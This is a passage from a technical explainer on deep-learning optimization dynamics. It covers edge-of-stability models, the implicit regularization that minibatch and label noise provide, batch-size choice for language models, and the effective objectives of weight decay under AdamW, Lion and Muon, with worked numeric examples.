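Often several directions reach the limit together, and their oscillations interact in ways that can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided following each swing by averaging over them. On average the term that sends the parameters across the valley disappears, but the push towards lower sharpness remains. With one direction at the limit, the averaged path, or *central flow*, is

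dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average of x². This is smooth descent on the loss with a penalty on sharpness, and the strength of the penalty varies during training. To find σ², they used the observation that the sharpness doesn't rise past 2/η. Only one value holds it exactly level:

σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖²

In the two-parameter model this comes to 2c, as expected. The central flow is meant to predict the path training follows. It assumes the set-point of 2/η, so it cannot explain why training has one.

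Substituting this σ² into the central flow removes from the gradient exactly the part that would raise the sharpness. The parameters move downhill until the sharpness reaches its limit, then continue downhill while the sharpness stays at that limit. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. The learning rate sets both the speed of travel and the sharpness limit.

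This also explains the uneven loss curve. Along the central flow the loss never rises, although it falls more slowly than it would without the fence. The real parameters are on the valley walls, where the loss is higher by σ²/η on average. In the two-parameter example, the loss is −10 at the midpoint and 0 at the two points that training visits. A jump in the loss during a real run can therefore come from a larger oscillation, with no setback in progress along the valley.

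Cohen and colleagues tested the flow on several kinds of network. It predicted the path of the parameters, the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations, even with three directions at the limit at once. Plain gradient flow drifted increasingly far from the real path, and the gradient-norm penalty did not fix this, because it fails at the edge. The derivation is informal, and the predictions get worse at very large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. Errors also build up more often with cross-entropy than with squared error.

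### Rod Flow and Edge Flow

In the central flow, the sharpness stops rising exactly when it reaches 2/η. In real training, it first overshoots 2/η because the oscillation takes time to grow. Two models from 2026, Rod Flow and Edge Flow, give the oscillation its own equation, but only Edge Flow was designed to follow the overshoot.

*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treated two successive settings of the parameters as the ends of a rod and described how the rod's midpoint and length change. On the two-parameter loss √(1 + x²y²), this model followed gradient descent precisely, while the central flow visibly deviated from it. On real networks, Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow for a convolutional network but somewhat less accurate for a transformer and a simple layered network. Regis and Chewi began these comparisons only after gradient descent had settled at the edge, because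 they were not trying to model the overshoot, which they thought hard for any smooth model to capture.

When Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, started Rod Flow earlier in training, the sharpness went straight past 2/η and kept climbing. The rod's length depended on the whole step, including the slow movement along the valley, so crossing 2/η did not set off exponential growth. Edge Flow keeps the oscillation separate from the slow movement, and its size x obeys

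dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The sharpness keeps rising while x grows, then falls back and swings around 2/η with decreasing amplitude. Gradient descent does the same.

The delay produces loss spikes. During the stable part of training, the oscillation shrinks almost to nothing. In full-batch experiments, rounding error of about 10⁻⁸ restarts it. When Marion raised the minimum size of the oscillation in Edge Flow, both the overshoot and the spike got smaller. This suggests that adding a little noise along the sharpest direction could make large training runs more stable, but Marion has not tried it at scale.

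*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) then corrected Rod Flow by removing the slow movement from the rod's length. The new version follows gradient descent through the overshoot. It stayed three to four times closer to gradient descent than the next-best model on a simple layered network and a convolutional one. On a vision transformer, all the models were within a factor of two of one another, and the central flow was slightly ahead.

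Regis and Chewi also showed that averaging Rod Flow over about two of its cycles gives the central flow. Explaining how training enters the edge of stability requires Rod Flow or Edge Flow, but the central flow is usually enough to predict where a long run ends up. The accuracy of all three models varies during training. In one run, the errors of both Rod Flow and the central flow grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the limit, although both stayed far closer to the real path than gradient flow did.

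The corrected theory also covers Adam. Adam rescales each parameter's step, so the relevant sharpness is the sharpness of the rescaled loss. With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, this sharpness stayed within a few per cent of 38/η in all three networks that Regis and Chewi tested.

### Minibatches lower the limit

All these models describe full-batch training. With minibatches, the sharpness of the training-set loss doesn't level off at any particular value. Larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower, as Cohen and colleagues noted in 2021.

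Cohen explains in the talk that gradient noise keeps the parameters moving from side to side even when the valley is gentle enough for stable descent. The push towards lower sharpness depends only on the size of that movement, so it begins before the sharpness reaches 2/η. Suppose each slope in the x direction of the two-parameter model has a random error with a standard deviation of 6, with η = 0.1 and c = 0.5 as before. The noise then holds the average of x² at 1 when y is 18, so the sharpness balances at 18 instead of 20.

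Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) named the minibatch regime the *edge of stochastic stability*. Each step responds to the curvature of its own minibatch's loss, so the sharpness of the training-set loss may not have a fixed limit. The 2021 experiments had already suggested this. Minibatch training still seems to regulate some quantity, but the simple formula S = 2/η applies to full-batch training.

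### A goal or a ceiling?

For full-batch training, the loop has all four parts of a thermostat: a sensor, a correction, a reference and a comparison. The program never computes the sharpness, S, but the oscillation works as a sensor for it, because it grows when S is above 2/η and shrinks when S is below. The correction is the push towards lower sharpness. The reference is 2/η, which appears nowhere in the loss or the code but follows from the arithmetic of the update. The comparison takes place in the multiplier 1 − ηS, which drops below −1 when S exceeds 2/η. The learning rate, η, acts as the dial, since changing it moves the sharpness to a new setting without changing the loss function.

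In one way, this is a less convincing case of feedback than ordinary gradient descent. Gradient descent differs from a marble rolling in a bowl because its measurement and correction are separate. In the sharpness loop, the same bouncing both registers the excess curvature and reduces it, so measurement can't be disconnected from correction and the loop is more like the marble.

The way the loop trades sharpness against loss suggests that 2/η is a constraint rather than a goal. If low sharpness were a second goal, as with a fixed penalty in L + λS, training would give up some reduction in loss to lower the sharpness wherever the parameters happened to be. In the central flow, the strength of the penalty varies. It is zero when the sharpness is below 2/η, and also at 2/η if descending the loss would lower the sharpness anyway. Otherwise, it is just strong enough to stop the sharpness from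 rising. Mathematicians call a quantity that enforces a constraint in this way a Lagrange multiplier.

Progressive sharpening, which comes from the loss, raises the sharpness to 2/η from below. The loop only limits the sharpness, much as a speed limiter caps a lorry's speed while the driver keeps a foot on the accelerator. On a quadratic loss the sharpness never changes, and in an easy task it may never reach the limit. When the sharpness drops late in training with cross-entropy, the loop does nothing to restore it.

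A good objection to this argument is that a heating thermostat is one-sided too. It never cools the house, and the temperature holds steady only because the weather keeps pulling it down. Considered only as mechanisms, the two are much alike, since the thermostat enforces a minimum temperature and the edge of stability enforces a maximum sharpness. The thermostat's 20 degrees is a goal because someone in the house wants that temperature, whereas engineers choose η to make training fast and reliable, usually with no particular sharpness in mind. The value 2/η is therefore a side effect on accounts that define purpose by people's desires, but on the purely mechanical account it is as much a set-point as the thermostat's 20 degrees.

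"Minimize the loss with sharpness at most 2/η" predicts what training does better than a description with two separate goals, which would wrongly predict that training resists a fall in sharpness. The single-goal description qualifies as an effective objective because it predicts the course of full-batch training in advance, from the learning rate alone and with no fitted constants.

The sharpness ceiling of 2/η can change where training ends, because gradient descent cannot settle at a sharper minimum, even one with zero loss. In the earlier model with loss ½(1 − ab)², gradient flow ended at a zero-loss point with a sharpness of 3.61. With η = 0.6 the ceiling is 3.33, so that point is unstable, but flatter zero-loss points are still available, the flattest with a sharpness of 2. If η is greater than 1, the ceiling is below 2 and every zero-loss point is unstable.

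## Does minibatch noise change the objective?

Almost all real training uses minibatches, so every step follows a gradient that is slightly wrong. On a quadratic loss ½Sx², the effect of these errors has an exact formula. Suppose each measured slope is the true slope Sx plus a random error ξ, which averages zero and has variance σ². The update is

x ← (1 − ηS)x − ηξ

The first term shrinks the spread of x and the second widens it. If x has variance V before a step, it has variance (1 − ηS)²V + η²σ² afterwards. The two effects balance when

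V = ησ²/(S(2 − ηS))

With S = 4, η = 0.1 and σ = 1, V is 0.0156, so x is typically about 0.125 from the minimum. The average loss is ½SV, or 0.031, compared with zero at the minimum.

Noise raises the loss here but doesn't move the minimum. The errors average to zero, so the average of x approaches the minimum at the same rate as it would without noise. Averaging over B independent examples divides σ² by B, and halving the learning rate cuts the excess loss from 0.031 to 0.014. Lowering the learning rate late in a run, as is usual, therefore removes most of the excess.

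In an asymmetric valley, noise shifts the average position of x. If the loss rises faster to the right of the minimum than to the left, the gradient pushes x back more strongly from the right, so x averages slightly left of the minimum. For a third derivative k, the shift is about kV/(2S). With k = 4 and the numbers above, that is 0.008, far smaller than the spread of 0.125.

### Drift along the valley floor

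Noise can have a much larger effect where the loss has no slope to oppose it. Consider a loss with two parameters:

L = ½(1 + y²)x²

Every point with x = 0 has zero loss. These points form the floor of a valley whose walls have curvature 1 + y². With exact gradients, x goes to zero and y stops wherever it is by then.

Now suppose each measured slope in x has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the slope in y has none. The slope in y is yx². When y is positive, this slope is positive on both sides of the valley, so every move away from the valley floor lowers y. At y = 1 the curvature is 2, and with η = 0.1 the variance of x is 0.1/(2 × 1.8) = 0.028. On average, y falls by 0.1 × 0.028, or about 0.0028, per step. It falls from 1 to 0.5 in roughly 200 steps, then continues towards 0, where the walls are gentlest. By contrast, without noise the distance from the valley floor would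 shrink by a fifth at every step.

This is the same push towards lower sharpness that operates at the edge of stability, except that here noise causes the sideways movement. The drift is slow because the learning rate affects both the size of the excursions and the size of the step in y. Halving η makes the drift more than four times slower.

The drift barely lowers the average loss, which is 0.028 at y = 1 and 0.026 at y = 0. The curvature at y = 0 is half that at y = 1, but x spreads out further as the curvature falls, and the two changes nearly cancel.

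The drift also depends on the noise persisting. If a model can fit every training example exactly, minibatch noise vanishes on the valley floor, so y would stop changing once x reached zero.

### Training on deliberately wrong answers

Researchers can keep the noise going by corrupting the answers. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied training in which each step adds a fresh random number, averaging zero, to the correct answer. They considered models with zero error on the uncorrupted training data and asked which of them attract the noisy training process. They proved that a zero-error setting w attracts it exactly when w is a local minimum, among zero-error settings, of

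(1/n) Σ ‖∇h(x_i; w)‖², summed over the n examples

Here ∇h is the sensitivity of the model's output to its parameters. For squared error, this quantity is proportional to the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

One experiment fitted a small network to 12 points on a graph. Without label noise, five random initializations led to five different curves, all with zero training error. With label noise, ten initializations led to much simpler curves, which ran straight between points that lay in a line. In a similar experiment with label noise, the loss first fell close to zero, and then the curve slowly straightened until its length was about 4.3, compared with 5.2 without noise.

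Blanc and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a 100-by-100 matrix with a simple hidden structure from 2,500 measurements. Training quickly fitted the measurements with or without noise, but only training with noise recovered the matrix. Recovery took longer than fitting by a factor that scaled as the inverse square of the learning rate, as in the valley example.

They point out that adding δ or −δ at random to each answer is the same as training on two copies of every example with contradictory answers. Ordinary data that no model can fit, which probably includes text, might therefore have a similar effect.

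The proof of Blanc and colleagues covered only very small movements along the valley floor. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to long distances and larger learning rates. Under certain conditions, they proved, training with label noise gets close to a stationary point of L + λR, where

λ = ησ²/B and R = −(1/2η) Σ log(1 − ηS_i/2), summed over the curvatures S_i

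In these formulas, σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size. The valley example shows where R comes from. Its loss is for a model that outputs x√(1 + y²) when the correct answer is 0. If the correct answer is instead +1 or −1 at random, the slope error at y = 1 has a variance of 2, and y falls by 0.0056 per step, the same amount as in descent on λR.

For small learning rates, R is about a quarter of the sum of the curvatures. At larger learning rates, it disproportionately penalizes the directions with the highest curvature. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 2 adds 0.53 to R and a curvature of 18 adds 11.5, about 22 times as much. The penalty becomes infinite at a curvature of 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

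Damian and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They started from two solutions that classified all the training pictures correctly but did badly on new ones. The first came from full-batch training and scored 76 per cent on new pictures, while the second came from a network that had first been made to memorize random labels and scored 48 per cent. They then trained from each solution with batches of 256 and a 20 per cent chance of scrambling each label. The first run reached the accuracy of ordinary minibatch training, and the second came within 1 per cent of it. Accuracy rose closely in line with the fall in total curvature.

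Label noise does change the objective. The formula for the new objective, L + λR, is fixed before training, and it predicts movement away from points where the stated loss is already zero. But people add label noise on purpose, and it has a convenient structure because, where the loss is zero, the noise is strongest in the directions in which the loss rises fastest. Minibatch noise need not have this structure.

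### Uneven noise and a different potential

A more radical claim is that ordinary minibatch training descends a different function altogether. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, approached the question through the places training visits in the long run. Let ρ(w) be the probability density of finding the parameters at w after a very long time. They defined a *potential*

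Φ(w) = −(η/2B) log ρ(w)

which is low at the places training visits most. They proved that Φ equals the loss only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point.

For example, suppose a quadratic loss has curvatures of 4 and 1 in two directions, and the noise variances in those directions are also 4 and 1. For small steps, V is about ησ²/(2S), which is η/2 in both directions. Φ is therefore equally curved in both directions, although the loss is four times as curved in one as in the other.

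Uneven noise can also make the parameters circulate. Suppose the curvature is 5 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction, η = 0.1, and the noise always pushes x and y up together or down together. After a push from the minimum to (1, 1), x halves at each step while y shrinks by a tenth, so three steps later the parameters are at about (0.13, 0.73). They have moved anticlockwise around the minimum. A push to (−1, −1) leads to about (−0.13, −0.73), which is also anticlockwise. Over many pushes, these movements add up to a steady rotation. Steepest descent on a fixed function cannot produce a rotation, because it always lowers the function's value and so can't return to a point it has left.

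In both examples, Φ and the loss still have the same minimum, but Chaudhari and Soatto argue that in deep networks the places training visits most are generally not stationary points of the loss, and that the gap grows in proportion to η/B. Such a gap can arise when the strength of the noise varies with position. If noise is stronger to the right of a quadratic's minimum, x leaves that side quickly and spends longer on the left, where the noise is weaker. The most visited point is then left of the minimum, although the average position is still exactly at it. Whether the noise has moved the target depends on whether "target" means the most visited point or the average position.

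Their measurements support the premise better than the conclusion. In three kinds of network, the noise acted in only 0.3 to 2 per cent as many independent directions as there were parameters. To look for loops, they trained a small network on shrunken pictures of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs and analysed how the weights moved after the first 1,000 epochs. They found slow, wave-like components in the movement, and weights that stayed correlated over long periods. These correlations are weak evidence of loops, because noisy movement in a gently curved direction also takes a long time to die away.

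The theory also assumes that training has a single long-run distribution, whatever its starting point. This assumption fails if a model can fit all its data exactly, because training can then stop at any perfect solution.

Damian and colleagues reached a related conclusion using a different analysis. When the noise can have any shape, the penalty on curvature depends on the noise's shape at the current position, so the penalty changes as the parameters move. One fixed function sometimes accounts for all these penalties, but in general none does, and they constructed an example in which minibatch training cycles forever. This training has no effective objective, although it still consists of corrections based on the gradient of the stated loss.

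### Does the noise help on new data?

Researchers long suspected that small batches led to better results on new data, but early comparisons were often unfair. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger batch means fewer updates, and a learning rate that suits one batch size may not suit another. To control for both, Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at each batch size and searched separately for the best learning rate. They trained the classifier 15 times at each learning rate and averaged the best 12 runs.

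| Batch size | Final training loss | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

The largest batches reached a lower training loss than batches of 2,048 but did up to 5 percentage points worse on new pictures. For the same number of updates, larger batches also require more passes through the data, which could cause overfitting. But Smith and colleagues found that batches of 16,384 did no better with fewer updates.

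They explain the result with the *temperature*, η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which measures the strength of the noise. Up to a point, an engineer can double both the batch size and the learning rate and keep the temperature constant. Eventually the learning rate reaches the limit set by the curvature, and increasing the batch size further reduces the noise.

A second experiment used batches of 64 and varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. As training lengthened, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the rate that gave the best accuracy on new pictures fell only by a factor of 2. Further tests indicated that the benefit came mostly from noise early in training. By the end of a standard run, the learning rate was about a thousandth of its starting value, so little of the spread around the minimum can have remained,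 and the noise's lasting effect was on which solution training reached. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these results hold for one way of lowering the learning rate and a limited set of networks.

Noise is apparently not the only way to get this benefit. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained modern networks on CIFAR-10 with the full batch at every step, using explicit regularization in place of the noise. They got about the same performance as strong minibatch training. They suggest that full-batch training has a poor reputation partly because researchers have spent much more effort tuning small-batch methods.

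The two results are compatible. If noise acts like an extra term in the loss, adding a suitable term to the loss should make the noise unnecessary. The success of Geiping and colleagues therefore counts against the idea that randomness is essential, but randomness may still change the objective.

### When training sees each example once

All these experiments trained on the same pictures many times, whereas developers have often trained large language models with a single pass, or less, through the available text. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared the two situations directly in *Beyond Implicit Bias*. They mainly tested an image classifier trained on 5 million synthetic pictures and GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, trained on C4, a large collection of web text. They compared batch sizes after equal numbers of updates, so larger batches used more data.

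With repeated passes over a small part of the data (50,000 pictures, or about 100 million tokens), large batches were ahead at first but then got stuck, and small batches overtook them, which is the familiar pattern. With a single pass, larger batches were better throughout. A third test, on ImageNet photographs, gave the same result, but it only approximated a single pass with ten passes over randomly altered pictures.

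Vyas and colleagues tested whether larger batches did better because they led to a different and better solution. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60 per cent of the way through the run. The loss dropped sharply, then followed nearly the same curve as the loss of a model trained with batches of 512 from the start, but some steps behind. Switching from large batches to small ones raised the loss just as abruptly.

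They also compared the models' predictions. After the switch, the formerly noisy model's predicted probabilities differed from a low-noise model's about as much as those of two low-noise models with different random starts differed from each other. Vyas and colleagues conclude that, in a single pass, noisy training follows roughly the same "golden path" as noiseless training. They claim this only for the loss and the predictions, and say that a simple version of the claim fails for the weights.

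This is consistent with the theory of drift. Next words are unpredictable, so the noise never vanishes in language-model training, and the drift should be stronger than in a classifier that has memorized its data. But drift between solutions of equal loss can improve results on new data only if those solutions differ in expected loss. When training repeats the same data, solutions with the same training-set loss can have very different expected losses. A single pass descends the expected loss directly, so solutions of equal loss have the same expected loss, and drifting among them cannot improve it. The noise still adds its excess loss, as in the quadratic example.

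This argument does not exclude the possibility that noise carries the parameters out of a poor region early in training and into a better one. The experiments with changing batch sizes are evidence against this for the models and batch sizes tested.

Single-pass training also weakens the link with the training-set loss. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives an extreme example. Suppose each input contains 1,001 numbers. One is 10 times the right answer, and the other 1,000 are irrelevant, with a typical size of 1. A linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step on a single example whose right answer is 1. With a learning rate of 1/1,100, it fits that example exactly, but its average squared error on new inputs is 0.83, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

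With a learning rate of 1/110, the model predicts 10 for the training example, a squared error of 81, but its error on new inputs is only 0.09. The larger step gives nearly the right weight to the informative number. It also gives weight to the irrelevant numbers, whose contributions add up on the training example but mostly cancel on new inputs. Ranade and Sahai prove that one-pass training with a large learning rate can produce the same combination of high training error and low error on new inputs over a whole dataset, with the training error sometimes rising along the way. Their setting is simplified and linear, but the result shows that training can reduce the expected loss while the training-set loss gets worse.

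### Choosing a batch size for language models

If noise doesn't help reduce the loss in a single pass over the data, batch size can be chosen for computational efficiency, as Vyas and colleagues recommend. Small batches require less computation per update, while large ones make each update more accurate and let more processors work at once. Their comparison used equal numbers of updates, but developers usually have a fixed amount of text or computing time, so a larger batch means fewer updates.

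In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) fixed the amount of text at 1.7 billion tokens and tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size. SOAP gave the lowest loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by a margin of up to 0.012. At 2 million tokens it came third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. Optimizer rankings from tests at one batch size may therefore not hold at another.

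Noise can reverse such a ranking on a quadratic loss. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01 along some direction, plain descent removes a thousandth of the error in that direction per step. Newton's method divides each slope by the curvature, so it removes a tenth of the error per step, but it also multiplies the noise by 100. If the noise has a variance of 1, the excess loss is 0.025 for plain descent and about 2.6 for Newton's method. Averaging over 1,000 examples reduces the excess loss for Newton's method to 0.0026, which makes the method attractive. Dang and colleagues proved that the better method can change with batch size even when each uses its best learning rate and momentum.

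They then looked for the directions responsible in a real language model. Partway through training they raised the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, and the loss became higher than in a run that kept the small batches. They repeated the switch but kept small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. This removed 35 to 59.5 per cent of the gap over the next 8 per cent of training. Doing the same for 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3 per cent.

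All of this is about how fast the loss falls in different directions and how much excess loss the noise adds, so none of it requires a second objective.

### What equal loss leaves open

Noise can still affect a language model in ways that do not show up in the loss. The clearest case comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied a network trained to return its input unchanged. Training was strictly single-pass, with fresh examples at every step, yet noise still determined how the computation was divided among the layers. In a three-layer network, only the first and last layers adjusted to the unevenness of the noise, while the middle one scaled every direction equally. A penalty on large weights reduced the adjustment but did not remove it. Since all these solutions compute the same function, comparing their predictions, as Vyas and colleagues did in their study, would have shown no difference.

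The amount of noise that remains at a solution also matters. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) analyses single-pass training of a model in which each weight is u² − v², so many pairs of u and v give the same weight. The training targets contain no noise, so the minibatch noise disappears as the model improves. The paper derives an equation that has separate terms for the gradient of the expected loss and the minibatch noise, and that closely tracks training when the model has many parameters. For small enough learning rates, the expected loss in this equation falls to zero with high probability. The learning rate still affects the curvature during training. In simulations, larger learning rates could make the loss rise sharply while the curvature dropped.

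Cattaneo and Shigida found that changing the batch size reversed the effect of Adam's β₂ setting on sharpness in a language model. Training never repeated a batch, so sharpness can depend on noise even in a single pass over the data. Their theory predicts a similar reversal for β₁, which controls Adam's averaging of gradients. With β₂ at 0.999, raising β₁ should make training avoid steep regions more when batches are much larger than the noise scale, and less when they are much smaller.

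Sharpness may matter after the first stage of training. Cattaneo and Shigida cite recent findings that link it to how much a model's performance drops when its weights are stored with fewer bits, and to how much the model forgets when it is trained on something else. Two models with the same loss could therefore respond differently to later changes. Cattaneo and Shigida also acknowledge that sharpness is an imperfect guide, because rescaling a network's parameters can change it without changing the network's outputs. Noise does not always favour flat solutions either. Arditi and colleagues describe 2026 work by Xu and colleagues in which equal noise in every direction selected the flattest solution, but uneven noise could select a sharper one.

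Language-model developers are also reusing more training text as high-quality text runs short, and they often make several passes over the smaller datasets of later training stages. In those stages the training-set loss and the expected loss can differ again, so batch size may affect how well the model does on new text as well as how much training costs.

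## What is optimized when the update is not the gradient of the loss?

Developers of large models rarely use plain gradient descent. Their optimizers rescale the gradient, shrink the parameters at every step or, in reinforcement learning, build an update from rewards that cannot be differentiated. Full-batch gradient descent stops only where the gradient of the loss is zero, but these updates can stop elsewhere, so we have to work out what they optimize from the update itself.

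### Shrinking the weights

Adding weight decay to plain gradient descent, with λ for the strength of the decay, gives

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

This is the same as w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw), and λw is the gradient of (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. Plain descent with weight decay is therefore exactly plain descent on

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The two programs take identical steps, with or without minibatches, and programmers long treated them as one technique.

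Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that they are not the same technique in Adam. Adam divides each slope by its typical recent size. If the loss includes the squared penalty, Adam divides the penalty's slope as well, so a weight whose slopes are ten times as large as another's shrinks only a tenth as fast. Loshchilov and Hutter instead applied the decay separately:

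w ← w − η(u + λw)

Here u is the optimizer's update, computed from the loss alone. Engineers call this method *decoupled weight decay*, and Adam with decoupled decay is *AdamW*. On small photographs, AdamW made about 15 per cent fewer errors than Adam with the penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models.

Loshchilov and Hutter also proved that no squared-norm penalty reproduces decoupled decay when the optimizer scales the slopes of different parameters by different amounts. If Adam divided the slope of parameter i by a fixed number s_i, AdamW would descend L + (λ/2)Σ s_i w_i². But Adam's divisors change at every step, so this penalty would change too. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) says that AdamW's effective objective is "not, a priori, clear".

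### Where sign updates come to rest

A simpler case is an optimizer that uses only the sign of each slope, so that u is +1 or −1. Without noise, Adam behaves much like this, because a steady slope divided by its own size is ±1. Lion takes the sign of an average of gradients.

Let the loss be f(x) = ½(x − 12)², and let λ be 0.1. Below 12 the slope is negative, so u = −1 and the update is

x ← x + η(1 − 0.1x)

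From 0, x rises to 10, where the decay cancels the push from the loss. The slope of the loss there is −2, so the loss would still fall if x went higher. If someone moves x to 12, where the loss is lowest, x drops back to 10.

Moving the minimum of the loss shows what the process is optimizing:

| Minimum of the loss | Plain descent with decay rests at | Sign updates with decay rest at |
|---|---|---|
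| 8 | 7.27 | 8 |
| 12 | 10.91 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 909.09 | 10 |

Plain descent always stops short of the minimum by the same proportion. Sign updates reach the minimum if it lies between −10 and 10, and otherwise stop at the nearer bound. In the first row, x hovers around 8, climbing by 0.2η on nine steps out of ten and falling by 1.8η on the tenth. A fixed penalty of 0.1x² would give the 10 in the second row, but it would give 6.67 instead of 8 in the first. Minimizing the loss with |x| at most 1/λ gives all three results correctly, so it qualifies as an effective objective.

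The same reasoning works with many parameters. At rest, u = −λw. Lion's averages have caught up with the actual gradient by then, so each parameter either has a slope of zero or sits at 1/λ or −1/λ with the loss pushing it outwards. In symbols, the largest parameter has size at most 1/λ, and

λ w·∇L(w) + ‖∇L(w)‖₁ = 0

In the example, this is 0.1 × 10 × (−2) + 2 = 0. A point that meets these conditions is called a KKT point, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. It is the constrained counterpart of a stationary point, and for a bowl-shaped loss it has the lowest loss within the bounds. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion approaches such points from a suitable starting point.

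The bound hardly depends on the loss. If no entry of u is larger than 1, each step multiplies a parameter's excess over 1/λ by at most 1 − ηλ, whatever the gradients are. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, also show that, within the bounds, sign descent with decay is identical to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimizing a function under constraints. Each step moves a fraction ηλ of the way towards the corner of the allowed region where the loss would be lowest if its current slopes held throughout the region.

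### Muon and the spectral norm

Frontier developers are now shifting from AdamW to a newer optimizer, Muon, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026). Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. A matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its *singular values* are the stretching factors. Muon averages the gradient matrices and then sets all the nonzero singular values of the result to approximately 1, which is the matrix version of taking a sign. When the weights stop changing, the decay λW has to cancel this update, so the largest singular value of the weight matrix W, called its *spectral norm*, cannot exceed 1/λ.

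So Lion and Muon can have different objectives even with the same loss and the same λ. Suppose the parameters form a two-by-two matrix and the loss is half the sum of the squared differences between its entries and 8. With λ = 0.1, Lion limits the absolute value of each entry to 10, so it can bring every entry to 8. Muon limits the spectral norm to 10, and a matrix of four 8s has a spectral norm of 16. Muon therefore stops with every entry at 5, where the spectral norm is 10 and the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry is still −3.

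Chen, Li and Liu (2025) proved in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with decoupled weight decay converges to KKT points of this constrained problem from any starting point, under conditions that include suitably shrinking learning rates. How tight the bound is depends on the size of the matrix. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix whose entries are all 0.01 already has a spectral norm of 10.

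### The weaker result for AdamW

Xie and Li proved that if AdamW's parameters converge in full-batch training, they converge to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss with every parameter between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The proof assumes that AdamW's running average of squared gradients decays no faster than its running average of gradients (β₁ ≤ β₂), and it doesn't show that AdamW converges.

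In a test of the bound on a small language model, with λ at 1 and 2, the largest parameter approached the predicted limits of 1 and 0.5 when β₁ was 0.9 and β₂ was 0.95, and also when β₁ and β₂ were equal. With the common choice of 0.9 and 0.999, it exceeded those limits. A single Adam update can be larger than 1 because when gradients suddenly grow, the average of their squares increases only gradually.

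Noise pulls the other way. Suppose each measured slope in the example has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Adam then divides the average slope, x − 12, by roughly

√((x − 12)² + 100)

The result is well short of −1, so the decay balances it sooner. For small steps and a β₂ close to 1, x rests at about 5.5, which is neither the minimum of the loss nor the boundary. Averaging over 100 times as many examples reduces the error to 1 and moves the resting point to about 9.4. Batch size therefore helps determine AdamW's objective, even though it doesn't change the average gradient at any x.

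The bound may not matter much in practice. Li, Dong and Lin (2025), in *On the O(√d/K^{1/4}) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ1 Norm*, trained two image classifiers and GPT-2 with values of λ that allowed parameters as large as 100, 10 and 20 respectively, and the parameters stayed within those limits. They also proved that AdamW drives the average gradient of the stated loss towards zero when λ is small enough, but the proof requires much smaller learning rates and much longer averages than engineers use. In a noisy example they built with its minimum at 5, AdamW failed to reach the minimum with λ at 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, even though all three values allow parameters as large as 10. Division by a noisy gradient would explain that failure.

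If the bound is slack, the decay still controls the size of the weights. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, assumes that late in training each update is independent of the current weights. The updates then increase ‖w‖² by η²C per step, where C is the typical squared length of u, and the decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². They balance at

‖w‖² ≈ ηC/(2λ)

With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and updates of typical size 1, a typical weight is about 0.07, far below the limit of 10. This calculation does not use the loss. Lowering η during a run shrinks the weights, so Chou recommends making the decay per step proportional to η² to keep their size steady. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained its large Inkling model this way.

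The method of applying the decay can also determine which of several equally good solutions training reaches. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared the two methods over about 3,900 training runs of image classifiers. For each feature entering the last layer, they added up its weights across all the categories. This total does not affect the predictions, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

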